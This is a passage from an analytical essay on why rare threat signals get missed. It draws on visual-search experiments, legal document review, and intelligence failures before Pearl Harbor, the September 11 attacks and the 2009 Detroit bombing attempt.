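Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare is therefore reasonable if all errors are equally bad, but not if a miss does much more damage than a false alarm. If a miss does 50 times as much damage, roughly the ratio in the depot case, the best threshold at a base rate of 1% is about 1.7, and the searcher misses only 10% of targets. Managers have to persuade reviewers to use that lower threshold even though most of what they report will be harmless.

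Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in normal screening probably explains much of the difference, but a test session differs from a working day in other ways.

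Airport screeners also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure alone does not show how much rarity contributed, since people may overlook a well-hidden weapon no matter how common weapons are.

If the reviewers in the worked example missed 30% of the targets they opened, they would find 0.88 a day instead of 1.26. They might miss more than 30%, because true targets make up less than 0.1% of their flags, compared with 1% of the images in the experiment.

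People can miss an unusual kind of target even when targets in general are fairly common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* explains that players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, but the result suggests that reviewers who often find weapons at an airport could overlook their first message about a fuel depot.

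Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling searchers whether they had answered correctly. That change also increased false alarms.

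Feedback may determine whether the effect occurs. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more doubtful items as targets. Analysts get little feedback, so they may miss fewer rare targets than radiologists, or start to see plots in innocent messages. But they do learn when a predicted attack fails to happen, as officials did with the early reports of missiles in Cuba, and that could make them more reluctant to report threats again.

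Analysts also differ from these searchers in how they see the material. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes medical screening, where an image stays in view until the radiologist moves on, from older experiments in which signals appeared only briefly. Reading a text is more like screening, while watching live drone video is more like the older experiments.

### Judging and finding documents

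Lawyers do work closer to an analyst's when they review large collections of messages to decide which are relevant to a case. Separate reviewers gave the same answer on roughly 70–76% of documents in tests at TREC, a US research programme on text retrieval, and in a study of documents from the telephone company Verizon.

If every document has a right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong whenever two disagree, so disagreement on 24–30% of documents implies an average error rate of at least 12–15%. Reviewers can also agree often by chance when few documents are relevant. Two reviewers who each marked a random fifth of the documents as relevant would agree on 68% of them. Some disagreements reflect an unclear definition of relevance, which is a problem for analysts too.

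Blair and Maron (1985) tested whether people know how much a search has missed. Legal staff searched about 40,000 documents for material relevant to a lawsuit and believed they had found more than 75% of it. Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the true share was about 20%. The software found only documents that contained the searchers' chosen words, and many relevant documents used different ones. The study covered a single collection, so it does not show that the same people would have done better with a smaller one.

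The searchers were confident for a different reason than the handicappers. They could judge the documents they had retrieved but could not see the ones they had missed. Sampling the unretrieved documents corrects this when relevant documents are fairly common, as they often are in lawsuits, but it is much less useful for finding evidence of an attack. In the worked example, which has 10 true targets among a million items, only about one in a hundred random samples of 1,000 items would contain a target.

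## Pearl Harbor: telling signals from noise

On Sunday 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. They killed or wounded more than 3,400 Americans and destroyed or damaged 18 ships, including eight battleships. Because American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for over a year, many people asked how the attack could have been a surprise. *Pearl Harbor: Failure of Intelligence?* (Piacine, 1997) counts at least nine official investigations.

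Writers on intelligence often cite Pearl Harbor as a case in which irrelevant material hid a warning. The US Navy also had a backlog of thousands of Japanese naval messages that it intercepted before the attack but did not read until after the war. Less noise would not have solved this separate problem, because the messages were still in code.

### Wohlstetter's argument

The noise explanation comes from Wohlstetter's book, published in 1962. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, she finished it five years earlier, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, barred its publication. She had used only public documents, especially the 39 volumes that a joint committee of Congress published after the war.

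The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's conclusion that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. She held that it failed to anticipate the attack because it had too much irrelevant material, not because it lacked relevant material. She then qualified this. No person or agency ever held all the signals at once, so the complete picture could only be assembled afterwards. The last estimates of where Japan would strike left out Pearl Harbor, and officials did not know the hour of the attack or how much risk Japan would accept.

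The noise differed from place to place. In Washington, signals about Hawaii arrived among a vast number about the war in Europe. Other signs pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. In Honolulu, the Army worried about sabotage. On 27 November, Washington warned Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that war might be close. He replied that he had alerted his forces to prevent sabotage. The joint committee later criticized the War Department's planners for failing to tell him that this was not enough.

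False alarms made the signals harder to notice. Wohlstetter examined three earlier alerts, the last on 16 October, and how they affected people's reactions in December.

Secrecy rules also limited how people could use the diplomatic messages, known as MAGIC. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history the NSA published, lists about ten officials in Washington, besides the president, who received them. Wohlstetter found that these readers saw the messages only briefly and had no time to review them critically, and that each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. After July 1941, as a matter of policy, the commanders in Hawaii and the Philippines received nothing directly from MAGIC.

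Schelling's foreword to the book puts less weight on the quantity of material. He thought the danger lay in a "poverty of expectations", or "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". He called the failure cumulative and widespread, and argued that surprise includes everything that stops a government from anticipating effectively (reproduced in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

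The history of American war planning supports him. As Parker recounts, the Army and Navy began planning for war with Japan in the early 1900s and always assumed that Japan would attack the Philippines first. A 1938 version of the plan even assumed that Japan would attack without warning, so planners expected a surprise attack, but on the Philippines rather than Pearl Harbor.

The signs pointing south were also accurate, since Japan did invade Southeast Asia in the same campaign as the raid on Pearl Harbor. Evidence of an invasion fleet off the Chinese coast was noise for predicting an attack on Hawaii, but it was not evidence against one. Analysts who assumed Japan would attack only one of the two places would have been wrong even with few messages to read. Wohlstetter also stressed that people tend to notice signals that fit what they already expect, so she attributes the failure to both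 noise and wrong expectations.

### Three signals as they looked at the time

In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported to the State Department a rumour that Japanese forces planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble arose with the United States. American diplomats had heard it from Peru's minister to Japan. The report named the target and the method, but it was diplomatic gossip, and the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* notes that the United States lacked the sources in Japan to investigate it. No one could have confirmed in January that the attack would happen, because, according to Wohlstetter's study of Japanese planning, Japan did not decide on it until the last minute.

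On 24 September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. Army staff translated the request on 9 October. Related messages followed on 15 and 20 November. The joint committee concluded that intelligence officers and planners in Washington should have questioned the significance of these messages and sent them to the commanders in Hawaii.

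The rival reading was that this was ordinary spying. Tokyo was also seeking details of American ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and several places on the West Coast. A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 5% chance that Japan planned to attack Pearl Harbor. Suppose also that Tokyo had an 80% chance of requesting such a grid if it planned an attack, and a 20% chance of requesting one anyway. By Bayes' rule, the request should have raised the analyst's estimate to about 17%:

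0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17.

With these invented numbers, the request is a real signal, but an attack is still unlikely. Even so, a 17% chance of losing a fleet would justify telling its commander. The main risk of telling him was that Japan would discover that the Americans were reading its messages.

On 7 December, codebreakers read an instruction from Tokyo to its ambassador in Washington to deliver Japan's final diplomatic reply at 1 p.m. that day. The joint committee thought this should have suggested that Japan would very possibly take military action somewhere at that hour. In Hawaii it would be 7:30 a.m., 20 minutes before the attack began. But the message named no place, and the hour also suited a night landing in Southeast Asia, where Japanese troops did land in Malaya. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, tried to warn all the Pacific commands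 as soon as he saw the message, but his warning reached Short after the attack.

Together, the three signals give the target, the position of the ships and the hour. But they arrived over more than ten months, and the first came through a different department from the others.

### The naval messages that nobody read

The most detailed evidence was in a different channel, the radio messages of the Japanese Navy, most of which were probably in a system that the Americans called JN-25. To send a message in JN-25, a clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook of about 30,000 entries, which gave it a five-digit number. He then added a number from a second book, digit by digit and without carrying, so 25434 plus 81936 became 06360. To read the message, an American had to find the second number, subtract it, and then know what 25434 meant.

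By December 1940 American codebreakers understood the first version of the system well enough to hope to read messages soon on the day Japan sent them. On 1 December the Japanese Navy replaced both books. For two months some of its messages still used numbers from the old second book, which helped the Americans start breaking the new version. But throughout 1941 they were better at removing the added numbers than at working out what the code numbers underneath meant. They could read only a few current messages, mostly about ship arrivals and departures.

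Parker attributes this mainly to staffing and priorities. In December 1940 the Navy had 36 codebreakers in Washington and could spare only two to five of them for JN-25. He sees ample reason to believe that the emphasis had not changed much a year later. Most of the effort went into diplomatic messages, with the Navy handling those from odd days and the Army those from even days. Parker's shorter article, *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, links this arrangement to the two services' competition for attention within the Roosevelt administration. Diplomatic messages were readable and went to the president, so it was hard to argue for moving people to JN-25, which had produced almost nothing.

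More money alone would not have solved the problem quickly. The government had lifted its limits on naval recruitment in September 1939, but a year later the codebreaking organization had only 55 of the 75 people it was allowed. The Navy had been reluctant to train civilians, and its officers thought intelligence work would hurt their careers. In December 1941 the Navy had 444 people intercepting messages and locating transmitters, and 294 officers and code clerks, 26 of whom were travelling between posts. Parker describes a major imbalance between collection and processing.

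Between early September and 4 December 1941, Navy stations in Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in JN-25 and four other systems, or about 290 a day. The Navy could not read any of the five systems as the messages came in. Between September 1945 and May 1946, its codebreakers decoded and translated the messages that Parker discusses.

He prints 72 of the messages. In late October the First Air Fleet, which controlled the carriers, urgently asked for more people to adjust modified torpedoes. A message of 4 November arranged for a destroyer to collect torpedoes that four of the carriers would fire at anchored warships in an exercise. Other messages covered fitting tankers to refuel ships at sea and loading drums of oil onto the carriers, although the extra weight might strain their hulls. On 19 November the commander of the main fleet announced a communications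 exercise that excluded "the forces presently en route to the standby location".

A reader of these messages could have inferred that a carrier force was preparing to attack ships in harbour, far from any Japanese base. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft could not run in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's. Parker thinks that the messages would have changed Kimmel's mind, and that reading them in time would probably have altered the early course of the war.

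Parker may be too confident. None of the messages he describes named Pearl Harbor, so an analyst would have had to infer the target. He also chose the 72 messages knowing what had happened. They were about one in 370 of those intercepted, and an analyst in November 1941 would have had to notice them among reports on convoys, repairs and supplies. Clearing the backlog would therefore have left analysts facing the problem of noise that Wohlstetter described. The problem might have been milder, because analysts could have sorted the messages by sender and recipient, and many of the revealing ones went to or from the First Air Fleet.

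Wohlstetter could not have taken these messages into account. Codebreakers were translating them while the joint committee sat, but the Navy office that supplied documents to the committee did not receive them. Her claim that the relevant material was available therefore applies only to material people had already read, which lacked the most specific evidence.

### The carriers that analysts lost

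Even without reading a message, analysts could learn from who sent it, who received it and where the transmitter was. A unit in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort used this method, called traffic analysis, to report daily to Kimmel on the Japanese fleet. It followed the forces gathering for the invasions in Southeast Asia in considerable detail but lost track of the carriers.

On 1 November the Japanese Navy changed its radio call signs and began to conceal the names of individual units in message addresses. Two days later Rochefort's unit identified a new address as the First Air Fleet. It did not go back to the October messages in which the same fleet had been active, though those messages might have shown how the carriers were organized. Parker's records suggest that until 17 November analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines studied only traffic they could connect with the expected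 move south. The rest apparently went to Washington, where the Navy had no traffic analysts and was interested only in how the codes worked.

On 27 November the station in the Philippines reported, wrongly, that all the carriers of the First and Second Fleets were still in Japanese home waters. Rochefort's unit told Kimmel that it did not know where four carriers were. A carrier that was not transmitting could be in port or on its way to attack. The museum emphasizes the attacking force's strict radio silence, but Parker argues that the shortage of codebreakers mattered more, because the fleet had sent many revealing messages before it fell silent.

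Senior commanders treated the traffic analysts' reports as something close to rumour unless a readable message confirmed them. The reports also went to Washington by mail, which took about two weeks, so some of the material was more than a month old when officials there used it.

### The case that there was no warning to find

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that no intercept had named Pearl Harbor as a target. If he is right, there was no such warning for noise to hide. Parker, who sympathises with the codebreakers, agrees that the naval intelligence available at the time did not show that Japan intended to attack Pearl Harbor. The best evidence on the other side is the harbour-grid messages, which named the harbour but did not mention an attack, so they do not refute Kahn. But his standard is demanding, and the text in the depot case would not meet it either, because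 it did not name the depot.

Ariel Levite argued more broadly in his 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* that the United States had lacked good intelligence before Pearl Harbor, and that writers had been too quick to blame the people who interpreted it. He contrasted the attack with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. After Pearl Harbor, Rochefort's codebreakers switched to JN-25 and within months could read enough of it to conclude that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway. The US Navy was waiting, and its aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

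Richard Betts, a political scientist, disputed Levite's conclusions in a 1989 review, and Levite published a reply. One problem with comparing Pearl Harbor and Midway is that the United States and Japan had been at war for six months by the time of Midway, so nobody had to be persuaded that Japan would attack, and the remaining questions were where and when. The Navy also had a new commander in the Pacific, and its codebreakers had six more months of messages to work with. Intelligence improved at the same time as these other changes, so this one comparison cannot show how much better intelligence contributed by itself.

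In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl argues that a warning succeeds when it is specific and leaders are receptive to it. Both conditions held at Midway, where Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, trusted the codebreakers and positioned his carriers accordingly. Before Pearl Harbor, commanders had no specific warning and distrusted the traffic analysts who came closest to providing one.

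A different objection is that American intelligence did quite well. Stobie (2007), in *More to the Story*, compares the Navy's war warning of 27 November with what Japan did. The warning named the Philippines, Thailand or the Malay Peninsula, and possibly Borneo. Japan attacked all of them within about a week of the start of the war, most of them on the first day. Stobie argues that the disaster at Pearl Harbor has overshadowed the accuracy of these estimates. His argument weakens the claim that noise overwhelmed the analysts, since they identified most of the Japanese plan from the same material. The warning also shows how a largely correct forecast can mislead, because a commander in Hawaii who read that list would naturally suppose that the danger was elsewhere.

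Piacine, an Air Force intelligence officer, blames commanders more than analysts. The joint committee found that the officers in Hawaii knew war was imminent and recognized that an air attack was possible. It said they should have flown better reconnaissance, shared intelligence with each other and put their forces on higher alert. On this view, they did not need to know the target to take precautions. Piacine more or less admits that he had a professional interest in clearing his own field, an interest the committee did not share.

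Events in the Philippines suggest how much a general warning could help. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the small American fleet there, received the same naval warnings and regularly visited his codebreakers. Most of his surface ships had left Manila before the attack, and his fleet lost only a gunboat and two patrol aircraft on the first day. Parker gives the codebreaking organization much of the credit, but he also reports that Hart had to send the ships south because Washington had rejected his plan to keep the fleet at Manila. The Army in the Philippines did much worse. About nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when war had clearly begun, Japanese bombers caught many of its aircraft on the ground.

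### Where the evidence stopped

The evidence falls under all four kinds of miss, and one important item falls outside them.

| Evidence | Where it stopped | Part that noise played |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor | Never collected | None |
| Naval messages, September to December 1941 | Collected but not read in time | None, since they were still in code |
| Grew's report of a rumour | Read but misjudged | Some |
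| First Air Fleet's radio traffic | Partly misjudged, partly not joined to the rest | Some |
| Harbour-grid messages | Read but misjudged, and not delivered to Hawaii | Probably large |
| War warning of 27 November | Delivered, but Hawaii took too few precautions | Some, through earlier false alarms |

Noise is most convincing as the reason analysts overlooked the harbour-grid messages, which resembled many other requests from Tokyo. But the analysts' expectations may explain as much. An analyst who thought an attack on Hawaii plausible would have had a reason to pick those requests out, and the surviving evidence is not enough to separate the two causes. The decision not to send the messages to Hawaii was a matter of secrecy and organization.

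The Americans did much better at Midway in 1942, after they moved codebreakers from diplomatic messages to naval ones, even though they now had a war to follow across the whole Pacific. If volume had been the main problem at Pearl Harbor, they should have done worse. The comparison is rough and has the weaknesses already described, but it suggests that noise contributed to the surprise there and was probably not the main cause.

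The unread naval messages are a closer fit for the claim that collection had outpaced analysis than anything in Wohlstetter's book. But intercepting fewer of them would not have helped the Navy. Codebreakers work out what code numbers mean by comparing many messages, so a larger collection makes each message easier to read. The Navy needed more people working on JN-25, and it could have taken some from those translating diplomatic messages on odd-numbered days.

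## The September 11 attacks: warnings held in separate places

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda, the terrorist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

The intelligence committees of both houses of Congress investigated first, in a Joint Inquiry. Its *Final Report* (2002) concluded that the agencies had much valuable intelligence about bin Laden, but nothing that gave the time, place and specific nature of the attacks. They did have clearly relevant information, particularly when it was considered together. The independent 9/11 Commission reported in 2004, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) examined the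 FBI's part in more detail.

Before the September 11 attacks, officials had read much of the evidence that the inquiries later considered important, whereas the most revealing messages before Pearl Harbor were still in code. But the evidence in 2001 was spread across several offices, and the people who held one part often did not know about the rest.

### The threat reports of summer 2001

Reports of planned attacks rose sharply in the spring of 2001 and peaked in June and July. The president's daily intelligence briefing contained only six to eight short articles. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, more than 40 of these articles between 20 January and 10 September concerned bin Laden, about one every six days. On 24 May alone, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous caller's claim about a cell in Canada.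 A June report warned that something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen.

Senior officials mostly believed the reports. The US Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and operations against groups linked to al-Qaeda involved 20 countries. Some officials wondered whether bin Laden was only testing American reactions, but the long run of warnings did not dull attention the way false reports of missiles in Cuba had.

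However, the reports gave few details, and most pointed to targets overseas. When a report named no location, officials assumed the attack would be abroad. An article in the president's briefing of 6 August, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", was the 36th that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first devoted to an attack inside the United States. The National Security Council did not meet to discuss the article.

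Agencies responsible for domestic security did much less than those working abroad. On 5 July, representatives of several domestic agencies attended a briefing on the threat and understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas while domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already settled in the United States, so nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

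The summer's reports may have had nothing to do with the September 11 plot. If so, they were noise in the strict sense, but they still gave officials good reason to look harder at the evidence they already had.

### Two men the CIA had followed

In January 2000 the CIA tracked a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. It learned that he had a US visa but did not tell the FBI or add him to the State Department's watchlist. It then lost him in Bangkok. VOA's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks* reports that a CIA supervisor stopped someone from sending the FBI information about one of the hijackers.

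In March 2000, the CIA's bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of Mihdhar's companions, had flown to Los Angeles two months earlier. Several people opened it, but none acted on it. Unlike FBI agents, the unit's desk officers did not follow a case from beginning to end, and the officer who had handled the Malaysian meeting had moved on to other work.

By then both men were living in California. The Joint Inquiry found that they had numerous contacts there with a long-standing FBI informant. American intelligence agencies learned that someone named "Khaled" had contacted a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They did not report all of this information, partly because they judged some of it unrelated to terrorism. They learned only after the attacks that the caller was Mihdhar and that he had been in the United States when he called.

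Another opportunity came in January 2001, while the FBI and CIA were investigating the bombing of the *USS Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. Shown a photograph from the Malaysian meeting, an informant identified a man who had helped direct the bombing. The identification made Mihdhar look more dangerous, but the CIA did not resume its search for him or tell the FBI's main investigators. The informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer at the interviews usually did not translate for his FBI colleague. The colleague later received the CIA's official reports, but the identification appeared only in more detailed internal ones.

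On 11 June an FBI analyst took three photographs from the Malaysian meeting to New York and showed them to agents on the *Cole* case. The agents asked why the photographs had been taken. She had found NSA reports that partly answered the question, but she thought their restrictions prevented her from sharing them with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight but said nothing. He later explained that he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar, who had left the United States in 2000, received a new visa on 13 June and flew to New York on 4 July.

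The search began because a CIA official asked an FBI analyst working at the agency to go through the Malaysian material in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the March 2000 cable on 21 August. By 24 August both men were on the watchlist. On 28 August FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find Mihdhar but marked the request "routine". The 9/11 Commission says this allowed 30 days for a response, but *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication*, from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, says the FBI's manual set no time limit for routine requests.

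An experienced agent on the *Cole* case wanted to join the search for Mihdhar. Headquarters refused because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everybody involved had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had approved passing its information to the *Cole* agent, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing case. The New York office instead gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. That agent asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

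The amount of material is hard to blame for most of this, because one analyst found the crucial cable within four weeks while researching in her spare time. Nobody had been responsible for reading the file from beginning to end. Finding the men before 11 September would still have required luck, even though both had used their real names in the United States.

### The Phoenix memorandum

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memorandum suggesting that bin Laden might be sending students to American civil aviation schools. He had noticed an unusual number of people of interest to the FBI studying flying, aircraft maintenance or aeronautical engineering in the state. He recommended that the FBI list such schools, contact them, consult other intelligence agencies and seek visa information about applicants. Williams marked the memorandum "routine" because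 it set out a theory rather than a warning of a specific attack.

The Phoenix office did not enter the memorandum in the FBI's computer system until 27 July. Three days later a clerk sent it to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit at headquarters, who thought it belonged to the bin Laden unit. A colleague in that unit agreed to take it but wanted to do some research before sending it further. By 11 September her only work on it had been to pass a copy to an analyst in a field office, who read it and did not reply.

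She told investigators that her unit was flooded with requests about bin Laden and was handling dozens of leads a day from the *Cole* bombing alone. The FBI's strategic analysis division looked for patterns across cases, but its only analyst assigned to bin Laden had transferred in early July, and nobody had replaced her. The FBI had hired 36 analysts for international terrorism in 1996. About half left within a year, and by mid-2000 only ten worked on counterterrorism.

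The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also found that the computer system made this workload hard for managers to see. The first analyst closed the lead on 7 August because her unit chief wanted leads closed promptly, so a count of open leads would have shown the lead as finished before anybody had done the research. The system notified only the person assigned to a lead, and none of the supervisors to whom Williams had addressed the memorandum saw it before the attacks. One of them said he already reviewed 30 to 45 such documents a day, so he might not have noticed another.

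Of the three cases, this one fits the overload explanation best. But some people who read the memorandum thought the theory was weak. An agent on New York's bin Laden squad read it in August and doubted that bin Laden had a network in Arizona. Many people from the Middle East trained at American flight schools because they were cheaper and better than those elsewhere, so finding such students was weak evidence of a plot. The FBI did not require the agent to respond, so he did not tell Williams any of this.

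More time for research might not have stopped the attacks. Williams worried mainly that people with aviation jobs could sabotage planes or put explosives on them, not that they would fly planes into buildings. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memorandum would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take its next flight-school case more seriously.

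### The arrest of Moussaoui

On 13 August Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying, started training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation two days later and learned that he held jihadist beliefs and could not plausibly explain $32,000 in his bank account. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected that he was planning to hijack an aircraft.

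The agent wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. FBI headquarters doubted there was enough evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant, so the Minneapolis office tried to get an intelligence warrant. That required probable cause to believe that Moussaoui was working for a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI lawyers did not think the link was enough and declined to submit an application.

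The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no intentional misconduct and considered probable cause unclear, but it criticized the FBI for not reconsidering a criminal warrant. The disagreement was partly about what the law required, so another reader of the same file would not necessarily have settled it.

Evidence that would have confirmed Moussaoui's link to al-Qaeda existed before the attacks. Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport and was cooperating with the FBI, had seen Moussaoui in an Afghan training camp, but the bureau learned this only after the attacks. The FBI's London office gave the British government a written request for information about Moussaoui on 21 August, but British officials had many other terrorism inquiries and did not treat it as a priority. On 13 September Britain obtained intelligence that he had attended an al-Qaeda camp,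 and it told the United States the same day. A shortage of staff or attention may have delayed the British answer, but the FBI could have learned what Ressam knew simply by asking him.

On 23 August George Tenet, the director of the CIA, received a briefing on Moussaoui's arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the White House or the bureau's leaders. The FBI's acting director apparently heard nothing about the arrest before the attacks. On 4 September FBI headquarters sent other agencies a summary that left out the Minneapolis agent's belief that Moussaoui planned a hijacking.

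The Minneapolis office had also never received the Phoenix memorandum, according to a complaint quoted by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Yet the headquarters unit that disputed the Minneapolis warrant had closed the lead from that memorandum a few weeks earlier. By late August the search for Mihdhar was in the same section too, but nobody there was responsible for comparing the three cases.

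### Noise, rules and organization

Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor, that irrelevant material hid the signals, partly applies here too. After the attacks, FBI staff searched the bureau's files for terms such as "flight schools" and "hijackings" and found items going back to 1983. In one, from August 1998, an intelligence agency reported an alleged plan to fly an aircraft full of explosives from Libya into the World Trade Center. In another, from May 1998, an FBI pilot had noticed large numbers of Middle Eastern men learning to fly in Oklahoma. But the staff knew which terms to search for because of the attacks. In August 2001 the bureau had about 70 open investigations related to bin Laden, and an analyst would have needed some reason to pick out those about aviation.

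The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* suggests that analysts at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center could have worked out what terrorists would need to use an airliner as a weapon. The hardest requirement was a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. The analysts could then have asked other agencies to watch for suspected terrorists training on large jets, which would have made Moussaoui stand out.

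This is a good idea, but hindsight makes it look easier than it was. In March 2001 the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, warned about a truck bomb, which he called the terrorists' "weapon of choice". Analysts would have needed similar lists for truck bombs, attacks on ships and many other methods, and each would have produced its own false alarms. A list for airliners was still justified, because terrorists had planned to bomb 12 of them in 1995, and one of the men involved told investigators that he had discussed crashing an aircraft into a building.

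Rules about sharing information clearly mattered in the search for Mihdhar, but some barriers came from habit rather than law. The law allowed the *Cole* agent to join the search, and the CIA analyst in New York kept quiet partly because nobody asked him what he knew. Changing the law would not have corrected employees' misunderstanding of what it already allowed.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, puts more weight on organization. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she argued that the CIA and FBI had failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War, and she blamed the structure of the agencies and of American government more than individual officials. In her account, large agencies resist change, politicians gain little by forcing it on them, and many separate bodies can block it. The Phoenix case supports her argument. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the people who handled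 the memorandum had followed FBI policy and that the larger failure lay in the bureau's system.

The CIA's handling of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organized the attacks, also supports her. Prosecutors had already charged him over the 1995 plot, so the agency assigned his case to a branch that tracked down fugitives and had no analytical role. In April 2001 the CIA began studying information about a planner known as Mukhtar. In June there was another report that Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States. A cable of 28 August showed that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname. The CIA had all three pieces of information, but the unit that received the cable did not connect it with the other two.

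Richard Betts was less hopeful about reform. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous and every remedy creates new problems. For example, issuing warnings more readily produces more false alarms. He also thought that the people who receive intelligence make the crucial mistakes more often than those who collect it.

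Betts's argument is a useful caution against assuming that better analysts would have recognized Moussaoui's purpose. It is less persuasive about Mihdhar, because officials could have put a suspected terrorist with a US visa on a watchlist in January 2000 without predicting where al-Qaeda would attack.

### The airliner bombing attempt of December 2009

In 2004 the government tried to fix the division of information by creating the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies could use one another's reports. The government also collected more information, including records of Americans' telephone calls.

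On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The device did not explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had told American officials in Nigeria a month earlier that he was worried about his son's extremism. Intelligence agencies also had fragments of information about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, where Abdulmutallab had trained.

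In January 2010 the White House published a summary of its review, which concluded that the government had collected enough information to uncover the plot and had made it available to the analysts who needed it, but had failed to connect and understand it. Analysts had concentrated on the Yemeni group's threat to American targets in Yemen and had not followed up signs that it might attack the United States. A misspelled name also led the State Department to believe at first that Abdulmutallab had no visa.

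This time the defence relied more on the volume of intelligence. Michael Leiter, the centre's director, told Congress that it received thousands of pieces of intelligence and reviewed thousands of names every day. A report from one worried father could easily get lost among them. However, the Senate intelligence committee concluded in May 2010 that the centre was poorly organized for its task. More analysts now had access to reports, but the committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats.

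### What more analysts could have done

Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism in 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that only two analysts had been studying the threat from bin Laden and that he would have liked 500. More analysts would probably have helped with the Phoenix memorandum, because somebody could have done the research in August and the Minneapolis office might have heard about it while arguing for a warrant. With extra staff, the FBI might also have given the search for Mihdhar to a more experienced agent, although marking the request as urgent would not have required more people.

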